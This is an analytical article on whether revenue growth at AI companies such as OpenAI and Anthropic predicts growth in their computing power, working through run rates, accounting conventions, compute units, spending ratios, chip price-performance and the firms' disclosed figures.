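# Does Business Revenue Growth Predict Growth in Computing Power?

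## What is being predicted, and from which figures

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and then run them for users, on specialised chips in data centers. The industry calls the computing power of these chips "compute" and the running of a trained model "inference". Since 2023, both the compute and the sales of the leading AI companies have grown several-fold a year, and forecasters often use one to project the other, usually compute from sales. They reason that a company that triples its revenue can pay for about three times as much hardware and will probably need it to serve its new customers.

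Forecasters care about compute because it drives much of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that supplies much of the public data on both revenue and compute, says in its announcement *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) that companies keep improving their models by adding compute and staff. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI.

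The predictions start from revenue because revenue figures come out sooner and more often than compute figures. Epoch AI's database of AI companies has 74 records of revenue and 14 of spending on compute. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its power capacity over time, and only for three year-ends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on September 9, 2026, estimates five developers' compute as of December 2025. Three weeks earlier, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) had reported Anthropic's run rate at the end of July.

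### Whose revenue

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and sell access to them. They rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build and own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers buy chips from sellers such as Nvidia and AMD, and Google and Amazon also design their own.

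Suppose a user pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays Amazon $50 of it to rent compute, and Amazon spends $30 of that on chips. Each payment is revenue for the company that receives it. "AI revenue growth" could mean growth in any of these revenues, and adding them up would count the same money more than once.

Chip sellers' revenue is the most directly tied to hardware. The model in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between Nvidia's sale of a chip and the chip's first use, so chip sales give a forecaster a few months' notice at most. The estimates of world compute in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draw on chip sellers' earnings reports, so some of the agreement between chip revenue and compute comes from the method. Hyperscalers' revenue is a less precise indicator because these companies also sell advertising,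 office software and, in Amazon's case, groceries. Developers' revenue is the least directly tied to chips, but it reflects what users will pay for AI, and a link between it and compute would be the most informative.

Only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have usable figures. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found no revenue data for Meta's AI lab and none for Google DeepMind after 2020, because both sit inside larger companies. Even OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a clear-cut place in the chain. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade. Amazon also resells Anthropic's model, Claude, to its own cloud customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026. Anthropic has also begun to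 buy some chips of its own, for data centers that others operate, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

### A year's sales, or a month's sales times twelve

Calendar-year revenue is what a company sold from January to December. A run rate takes recent sales, usually one month's, and scales them up to a year. The two are equal for a company with flat sales and far apart for one that is growing fast. Take a made-up company that sells $100 million in December and whose monthly sales then grow by a steady percentage for the next twelve months:

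| Growth in monthly sales over the year | Calendar-year revenue | Run rate in the final December | Run rate ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.0 |
| 3× | $2.29 billion | $3.6 billion | 1.6 |
| 10× | $5.15 billion | $12 billion | 2.3 |

Both columns are correct, but they describe different dates. The tripling company's calendar-year revenue is almost exactly its run rate in July, so Heninger and Kidd assign annual revenue to July 1. Mixing the two kinds of figure in one series can distort the growth rate. If the company was also tripling the year before, it sold $0.76 billion in that earlier year. Comparing that with the $3.6 billion run rate makes growth appear to be 4.7× when it is really 3×. This could happen in practice because the revenue column described in Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* can hold either kind of figure.

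The gaps between actual annual revenue and run rate are just as wide. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, while its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Its run rate at the turn of the year was roughly $21 billion, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's from the combined $30 billion that You and Bye give.

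There is no standard way to calculate a run rate. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue; the software developer Willison (2026) quotes this description from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. Because 28 days is a short window, one customer's unusual spending can change the result a lot. A consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) points out that this bill would add $6 billion to a run rate.

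Companies also choose when to publish run rates. Heninger and Kidd leave run rates out of their analysis because firms report them only for some months, which they probably don't choose at random. Anthropic's 2026 announcements are consistent with this concern. It announced $14 billion with a funding round in February, $30 billion with a Google and Broadcom deal in April, and $47 billion with another funding round in May. Willison replies that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic invented the figures, but it could still have chosen favorable dates. Tully reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion. Four times that is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate Anthropic had announced in the middle of that quarter.

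### Who books the sale

Both developers sell partly through cloud platforms, but they account for those sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that when a customer pays $100 for Claude on such a platform, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its share. On sales hosted by Microsoft, that share was 20% before 2026, or $20 of the $100, and has been zero since a renegotiation in April 2026. A company books the full amount if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and only its share if it is an agent. Two companies with similar businesses can justify classifying themselves differently.

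Booking only its own share of sales through cloud partners would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic paid those partners $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. The difference is larger for OpenAI. Epoch AI records OpenAI's run rate in September 2026 as $50 billion. Earlier reports put it near $70 billion because they relied on an investor analysis that tried to include the cloud partners' sales.

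An accounting convention doesn't affect a company's revenue growth rate if the convention and the mix of sales stay the same, but it still determines which compute to match with that revenue. Anthropic pays for the chips behind its cloud-platform sales. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so using the $70 billion figure for OpenAI requires adding those chips to its compute. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and puts the effect of this choice on its compute estimates at 10 to 25%.

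### Dollars, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

How far behind OpenAI was Anthropic in compute at the end of 2025? The answer depends a good deal on the unit. These are Epoch AI's figures:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute during 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Power capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 74% |
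| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |

The 1.4 gigawatts figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a rival, so it deserves some suspicion. But the spread could exist even if the figure is accurate. Spending is a total for the whole year, while capacity is measured on the last day, so a company that adds most of its chips in the autumn has low spending relative to its capacity. Anthropic also relies heavily on custom chips from Amazon and Google, which may cost it less.

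Dollar figures are the easiest to compare with revenue but the least informative about hardware. In Epoch AI's data on chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much computing performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 generation. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets, is an even less precise measure of computing power because part of it goes to data center leases, power contracts and upkeep, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

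Gigawatts measure the electricity that the equipment can draw. They don't reflect improvements in the chips. OpenAI's power capacity, for example, tripled in 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled. Figures in gigawatts can also be ambiguous, because companies do not always specify whether they mean the whole data center or only the computers inside it. The whole data center, including cooling, draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much as the computers.

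An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip at its rated speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that rating counts as two. This measure comes closest to what most people mean by computing power, but it ignores memory and the connections between chips, which both matter for inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an Epoch AI index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counts of H100-equivalents are also rough estimates. The 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

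Some of these estimates are derived from spending. Epoch AI had no electrical power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it divided a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year by a rental price of $1.95 per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing Anthropic's revenue with that estimate therefore amounts to comparing its revenue with its cloud bill. OpenAI's figures are better evidence because they are based on disclosed power. Epoch AI also calculated them from spending as a check. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025 (1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents) but differ by about a third for the end of 2024.

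### Growth factors and doubling times

Growth this fast is easier to state as a yearly factor than as a percentage. A factor of 3× means three times as much as a year earlier, an increase of 200%. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g, where g is the yearly factor and ln is the natural logarithm. At 3× a year, a quantity doubles every 7.6 months and grows 27-fold in three years. At 4× a year, it doubles every six months and grows 64-fold in three years.

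Many reports cover only part of a year, so analysts annualize growth by raising the growth factor over m months to the power 12/m. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in about the first seven and a half months of 2026, which You and Bye convert to 7.5× a year. Annualizing also raises any error to the same power. If the final figure is 10% too high, a growth factor measured over a full year is also 10% too high, but one annualized from three months is 46% too high. A company's habit of announcing its good months therefore distorts a trend over two or three years only slightly, but it can badly distort a claim that growth sped up last quarter. You and Bye warn against taking such short-run calculations literally.

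### Moving together, forecasting and causing

"Revenue growth predicts compute growth" can mean three different things, which need different evidence.

Saying that revenue growth predicts compute growth may mean only that the two series move together. They clearly do, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will correlate closely even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether compute grows unusually fast in or after the years when revenue does. OpenAI's three disclosures of power capacity give two yearly growth factors, both close to 3×, so there is almost no variation in compute growth for revenue to explain.

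For a forecaster, revenue growth predicts compute growth only if knowing it makes a forecast of compute more accurate. The baseline for comparison is a forecast that extends compute's past growth and adjusts for data centers that companies have already ordered. If compute and revenue have both been tripling every year, revenue adds nothing to that forecast. Revenue becomes useful when it gives early warning of a change in compute's growth.

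The strongest claim is that revenue growth causes compute growth. This is true if a rise in sales unrelated to compute would leave a company with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Compute growth could also cause revenue growth, since a developer short of chips cannot serve more customers until new ones arrive. Or a better model could both raise sales and attract investors' money for chips.

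Revenue could predict compute without causing it, much as a falling barometer predicts rain. It could also cause compute and still add little to a forecast. If companies respond to sales by signing public contracts years before the chips arrive, a forecaster can use the contracts instead. While conditions hold steady, a reliable correlation with some lead time is enough to forecast from. But predicting how a slump in AI sales would affect data center construction requires knowing whether revenue drives compute, because a slump could break a correlation that formed during years of growth.

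## The arithmetic that links revenue to computing power

Three quantities determine how much compute a company can buy:

compute bought = revenue × compute spending ratio × price-performance

The compute spending ratio is spending on compute divided by revenue, and price-performance is the computing power that one dollar buys. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a ratio of 0.6 spends $6 billion on compute. If each $1 billion buys 50,000 H100-equivalents, the company gets 300,000. The equation is an identity because revenue and dollars cancel out and leave compute on both sides, so no data could refute it. It is useful because it splits a forecast of computing power into forecasts of revenue, the compute spending ratio and price-performance.

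When terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too:

compute growth = revenue growth × change in the ratio × growth in price-performance

Suppose revenue triples in a year, the ratio falls by a quarter, and a dollar buys 40% more compute. The amount of compute bought then grows 3 × 0.75 × 1.4 = 3.15-fold. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would have predicted 3× and been nearly right, but only because the falling ratio and the better hardware happened to nearly cancel. Revenue growth alone is a sound predictor if the other two terms stay constant, and it still works if they change at known rates that the forecaster can multiply in. Otherwise the error compounds. Someone who assumes a constant ratio when it is falling by 30% a year will overestimate compute by 43% after one year and by a factor of 2.9 after three.

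### The compute spending ratio

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $1.16 billion of revenue, a spending-to-revenue ratio of 2.0, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). When the ratio is above one, someone other than customers, usually investors, pays for part of the compute. A year later, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion against revenue of $16.29 billion, a ratio of 0.55. Its revenue had grown 14-fold and its compute spending 3.8-fold. Someone who knew the revenue in advance but assumed a constant ratio would have forecast $32.7 billion of compute spending.

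The ratio has to fall for a company to become profitable. A company breaks even when the ratio plus all its other costs, as a fraction of revenue, equals one. Anthropic's other costs were about 45% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it needed a ratio of 0.55 or less to avoid a loss. Its ratio was 0.58, so it made an operating loss of 3% of revenue.

But the ratio can't fall forever, because a developer needs chips to serve its customers. Suppose it always stays between 0.4 and 2, so that it can fall at most fivefold. If that fall happened in one year, it would cancel the effect of a fivefold rise in revenue. Spread over ten years, it would lower the annual growth factor of compute spending by only 15%. Revenue is therefore a better guide to the long-run growth rate of compute spending than to growth over the next year or two, at least for a company whose ratio starts far above the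 break-even level.

The ratio can also rise. Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, which means the ratio rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Revenue grew 47% between the two quarters, while compute spending grew about 77%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed the increase to compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this higher-cost compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's total.

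So Anthropic's computing power probably grew by less than 77% that quarter, since part of the extra money went to higher prices. The terms of the identity are not independent. A developer that runs short of chips pays more for each one, which raises its ratio of computing spending to revenue and lowers its price-performance. The ratio also rises, without any added chips, when a developer cuts the price of its own product and gains no new customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

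### Compute, staff and everything else

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published for their stock-market listings in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they are based on press reports from late 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
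|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Compute spending ratio | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

Compute is the largest cost at all three, at 57 to 70% of spending. Compute was a little under half of OpenAI's spending in 2025, if its $16.3 billion compute bill and The Energy Mag's $34 billion figure for total spending are on the same basis.

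The table also helps explain why the ratio tends to fall as a company grows. Inference compute follows sales fairly directly, because more customers send more requests. Research and training compute doesn't, because a developer has to train a model before it can sell anything, and the training run costs the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a million. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research and training, while Anthropic spent 0.9 times its revenue.

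The compute spending ratio is total spending per dollar of revenue multiplied by compute's share of that spending. For Anthropic, this was 2.16 × 70%, or 1.5, in 2025 and 1.03 × 56%, or 0.58, in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the fall came from total spending shrinking relative to revenue, as happens when a company stops losing money. Compute's share of spending also fell, though a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations exaggerates the drop. Without that charge, the share was 63%.

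Headcount has grown more slowly than compute spending. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that headcount has grown 2.4× a year at Anthropic and 2× at OpenAI, while compute spending has grown about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Compute spending per employee has therefore risen by 50 to 70% a year at these companies. Compute's share of total costs may still not grow, because pay per employee can rise too. Anthropic's stock-based pay alone came to $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*).

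### Price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 through 2025, with a 90% range of 36 to 66%. For each quarter, it multiplies the number of each chip sold by the chip's rated performance, adds the results for 24 kinds of chip, and divides by the total buyers paid. It then fits an exponential trend to the 12 quarterly figures. The 49% estimate is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, it is 45%.

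Earlier estimates were lower, at roughly 30 to 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) uses a historical rate of about 30%. The estimates use different methods. An older Epoch AI series tracks leading chips at their launch prices, calculating the price per chip as one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server. That price therefore includes the server and its networking, and the series gives each chip equal weight regardless of how many were sold. The newer method leaves out the server and gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on.

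The measured growth rate of price-performance also depends on the dates chosen, because price-performance improves in jumps. It rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money was spent on H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters of the series gives 40% a year, rather than 49%. A longer comparison gives some support to the higher rate. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also close to 50% a year.

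The 49% figure may be too high for many buyers. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which excludes the margin an outside customer would pay. It mostly uses one price per chip for the whole period, which misses later discounts as well as later increases, such as those in 2026. Its performance figures are theoretical peaks. A developer that rents chips pays an hourly rate set by the cloud market, which need not fall at the same rate as hardware prices.

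If the computing power that a dollar buys grows 36% a year, it will be 2.5 times as high after three years, and if it grows 66% a year, it will be 4.6 times as high. Even a forecaster who knew future revenue and spending exactly would therefore be uncertain about compute by a factor of about 1.8.

### One company over three years

The base case is a hypothetical developer with $2 billion of revenue that rents all its chips and spends $3 billion a year on them, a spending-to-revenue ratio of 1.5. Its revenue triples every year and nothing else changes. Each of the other rows alters the base case as described. Compute is measured relative to the amount the developer rents in the starting year, which is set to 1.

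| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: revenue triples every year | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 3.0× |
| Revenue stalls in year 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.1× |
| Ratio falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 2.1× |
| Price-performance improves 40% a year | 4.2 | 18 | 74 | 4.2× |
| Ratio falls and price-performance improves | 2.9 | 8.5 | 25 | 2.9× |

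In the base case, the company spends $81 billion on compute in the third year and takes in $54 billion in revenue, so investors have to supply at least $27 billion that year. If the ratio of compute spending to revenue falls to 0.5, the company spends $27 billion on compute and could make a profit, but it has only a third as much compute as in the base case with the same revenue.

The bottom row is the most realistic, but also the most misleading. Compute grows 2.9× a year and revenue 3×, and these rates are close only because the ratio is falling, which can't continue. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that compute simply follows revenue. If the ratio settles at 0.5 after the third year and revenue keeps tripling, compute growth will speed up to 4.2× a year. A line fitted to the first three years would miss this change.

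### The identity applied to the whole industry

The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown by about 70% a year. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, their purchases should grow 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2× a year. With the newer estimate of 45%, which, like the capital expenditure figure, is not adjusted for inflation, they should grow 2.5× a year. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

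The agreement is reassuring but weaker than it looks. Capital expenditure includes buildings and power equipment, so the calculation works only if chips make up a steady share of it. The five hyperscalers are also only part of the market. The 45% and 2.5× figures both come from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, so an error in those data would affect both.

The same data give spending on chips for each quarter, and adding up the quarters separates the growth of each year into its parts:

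| | Growth in spending on chips | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar must equal growth in compute, since Epoch AI derives performance per dollar from the other two quantities. (Its May 2026 estimate for newly installed compute was somewhat lower, at 2.7× for 2025.) Growth in spending fell by almost half, but growth in compute fell by less than a fifth because Blackwell chips arrived. A forecast for 2025 based on spending alone would have predicted a sharp slowdown in compute growth.

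The reverse could happen between chip generations. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth in compute sold has slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant. It notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next chip generation, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Compute bought and compute in place

For a company that owns its chips, the identity gives the flow of compute, or how much it adds in a year. Forecasters usually care more about the stock, or the total in place. The stock at the end of a year is the previous year's stock plus additions, minus any chips the company retires.

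Suppose an owner's stock of compute triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, because the owner adds 2. If the owner adds 2 more in each of the next two years, the stock grows 1.67× to 5, then 1.4× to 7. Annual purchases have not grown, but the stock has more than doubled in those two years, from 3 to 7.

If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, the owner can add the same 2 units annually while spending 29% less than the year before. If the owner holds spending flat, annual additions rise from 2 units to 2.8 and then 3.9. The next table starts from the same stock of 3 units and excludes retirements.

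| | Additions stay at 2 | Spending stays flat | Spending grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in spending each year | −29% | 0% | +70% |
| Growth of the stock, year 1 | 1.67× | 1.93× | 2.59× |
| Growth of the stock, year 2 | 1.40× | 1.68× | 2.46× |
| Growth of the stock, year 3 | 1.29× | 1.56× | 2.41× |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so the starting point is realistic. If spending stalled, the stock would grow much more slowly, but it would still increase about fivefold in three years. Even if spending kept growing at 70% a year, the stock's growth would slow from 3× a year toward the growth rate of the additions, which is 1.7 × 1.4, or about 2.4×.

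Developers that rent don't have this cushion. A year's rent pays for chips only for that year, so the number a developer can use depends only on that year's spending and the rental price. If the invented company's revenue stalls in the third year and its ratio and rental price stay the same, its compute stays at 9. If it had bought chips with the same budgets, it would have owned 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 units by the end of the second year, and buying 9 more in the third would have taken it to 22.

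So the same slowdown in sales affects computing power differently from company to company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their capacity should track their current budgets fairly closely, except where contracts fix their payments in advance. The hyperscalers' stock of chips reflects several years of spending, so this year's revenue affects only the newest part of it.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

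Companies often announce new capacity in gigawatts, so a forecaster needs to convert electrical power into computing power. Epoch AI starts from the power that a server draws per chip, which is 1,275 watts for an H100, and adds about 14% for networking and other equipment. That gives 1,453 watts, so one gigawatt runs about 688,000 H100s. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs 2,090 watts, so a gigawatt runs only 478,000 of them. But each GB200 has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, which means the gigawatt supplies 1.21 million H100-equivalents, 76% more than if it ran H100s.

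Among custom chips, a megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) of Google's recent chips supplies about 1,010 H100-equivalents, and a megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 supplies about 750. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is about 640 per megawatt. Electricity for cooling and other parts of the building probably accounts for part of the gap from 750.

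To convert OpenAI's power capacity into computing power, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before, to allow time for installation. It estimates that OpenAI had about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2024 and about 915 a year later. This 1.4-fold increase explains why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power capacity in 2025. The capacity added that year had about 1,040 per megawatt. Older chips lower a fleet's average, so a company that expands quickly also raises its computing power per megawatt quickly.

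The 1.4× gain matches the longer trend. Rahman finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that leading chips' computing power per watt has doubled about every two years, though the estimate predates Blackwell. Growth in gigawatts therefore understates growth in computing power by a similar factor each year. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year. With another 40% a year from better chips, its computing power would grow about 3.5× a year.

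A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. At that price, the 10.1 gigawatts that OpenAI would have to add by the end of 2027 would cost about $384 billion up front. OpenAI would rent most of this capacity, so the companies that own the data centers would pay most of that amount.

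## The record at OpenAI and Anthropic

### OpenAI's three year-ends

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), presents the company's revenue figures alongside its three disclosures of power capacity.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | about 1.9 gigawatts | 9.5× |
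| Revenue run rate | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion | 10× |
| Run rate per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | 1.05× |

Revenue and compute match closely. Friar writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought more sales, but three pairs of numbers are too few to settle that causal claim.

Elasticity puts a number on how closely the two series match. It is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. For growth this large, the calculation uses logarithms:

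elasticity of revenue to compute = ln(revenue growth factor) ÷ ln(compute growth factor)

For OpenAI, the elasticity is ln 10 ÷ ln 9.5, or 1.02. An elasticity of 1 would mean that revenue and compute grew in proportion.

The second decimal place is not meaningful, because OpenAI appears to round its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The rounding hardly matters for 1.9 gigawatts, but 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Capacity could therefore have grown between 7.4-fold and 13-fold, which would put the elasticity between 0.90 and 1.15.

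Any two quantities that both roughly triple every year will also have an elasticity near 1, even if neither affects the other. For example, nobody thinks Anthropic's compute spending drives OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI's revenue has an elasticity of 0.84 to that spending, which rose about 16-fold between 2023 and 2025.

### The same record in chips and in dollars

The result also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's gigawatts into about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. By this measure, computing power grew 17-fold and the elasticity of revenue to compute falls to 0.81, which means revenue rose by about 76% when computing power doubled. OpenAI's revenue run rate per H100-equivalent fell from about $19,400 to $11,500.

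Epoch AI derives the H100-equivalents from the same three power figures, so the whole difference between 1.02 and 0.81 comes from the estimate that a megawatt of OpenAI's capacity supplied 1.8 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023. The exact size of that gain is uncertain, but with the 2023 estimate held fixed, Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025 gives elasticities of 0.75 to 0.92, all below 1.

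Dollars move the answer the other way. OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These are totals for calendar years, so the fair comparison is with calendar-year revenue. A smooth curve through the three run rates implies that calendar-year revenue grew about 3.2-fold. Here is that one year in all three units:

| Unit of compute | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | Elasticity of revenue to compute | Elasticity of compute to revenue |
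|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 4.5× | 3.3× | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gigawatts | 3.2× | 3.3× | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spending | 2.4× | 3.2× | 1.3 | 0.8 |

OpenAI earned less per unit of computing power, about the same per watt, and more per dollar spent on compute. All three can be true because computing power was getting cheaper. Friar's claim holds well if compute is measured in gigawatts, but a reader who took "compute" to mean computing power would overestimate how closely it tracked revenue.

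Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference, which serves customers, and research and development, after giving research and development a larger share in 2024. Inference compute therefore grew even faster than total compute. If inference's share rose from 40% to 50%, inference compute grew 5.6-fold, and the elasticity of revenue to inference compute was only about 0.7. OpenAI was probably charging less for each unit of computing as its own costs fell, so the falling revenue per H100-equivalent doesn't show that it was using its chips badly.

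Forecasters need the last column of the table, which runs from revenue to compute. Suppose someone at the end of 2023 had known that OpenAI's revenue would grow tenfold by 2025 and assumed that compute would do the same. They would have forecast 2 gigawatts for 2025, which is almost exactly right, and 1.03 million H100-equivalents, which is 41% too low. Including the long-run gain of 40% a year in computing power per watt would have raised the second forecast to 2 million, which is 16% too high. That is fairly accurate, but it required knowing future revenue exactly.

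### Anthropic's accounts

Less is known about Anthropic's hardware than about OpenAI's, but its finances are much better documented. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on October 26. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to the end of September. The interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but they cover whole quarters and follow accounting rules, so the company has less room to choose a flattering date than it does with a run rate.

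Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its accounts show third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, which is consistent with that growth. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October.

Some of the quarterly figures for compute spending come from subtraction. For example, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, including $2.33 billion in the first half, which leaves $2.05 billion for the third quarter.

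| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue growth on the previous quarter | Compute spending growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $2.4 billion | 1.5× | about 1.2× |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 2.3× | about 1.4× |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.4× | 1.6× |
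| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.5× | 1.8× |

The compute figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the least certain, because it relies on a press report of $6.8 billion for the whole year that may not cover exactly the same costs. The figures for early 2026 are firmer. They imply Anthropic spent 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the first quarter, close to the 71 cents that Quartz (2026) reported in May from figures Anthropic gave to investors.

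Over the full year from the third quarter of 2025, revenue grew 12.3-fold and compute spending grew 4.8-fold, so the elasticity of compute spending to revenue was 0.63. But the quarterly figures vary too much to use that number with confidence. The elasticity was 0.55 between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 1.5 between the second and third. Even with third-quarter revenue known in advance, a forecast using 0.55 would have predicted a 24% rise in compute spending, compared with the actual rise of 77%.

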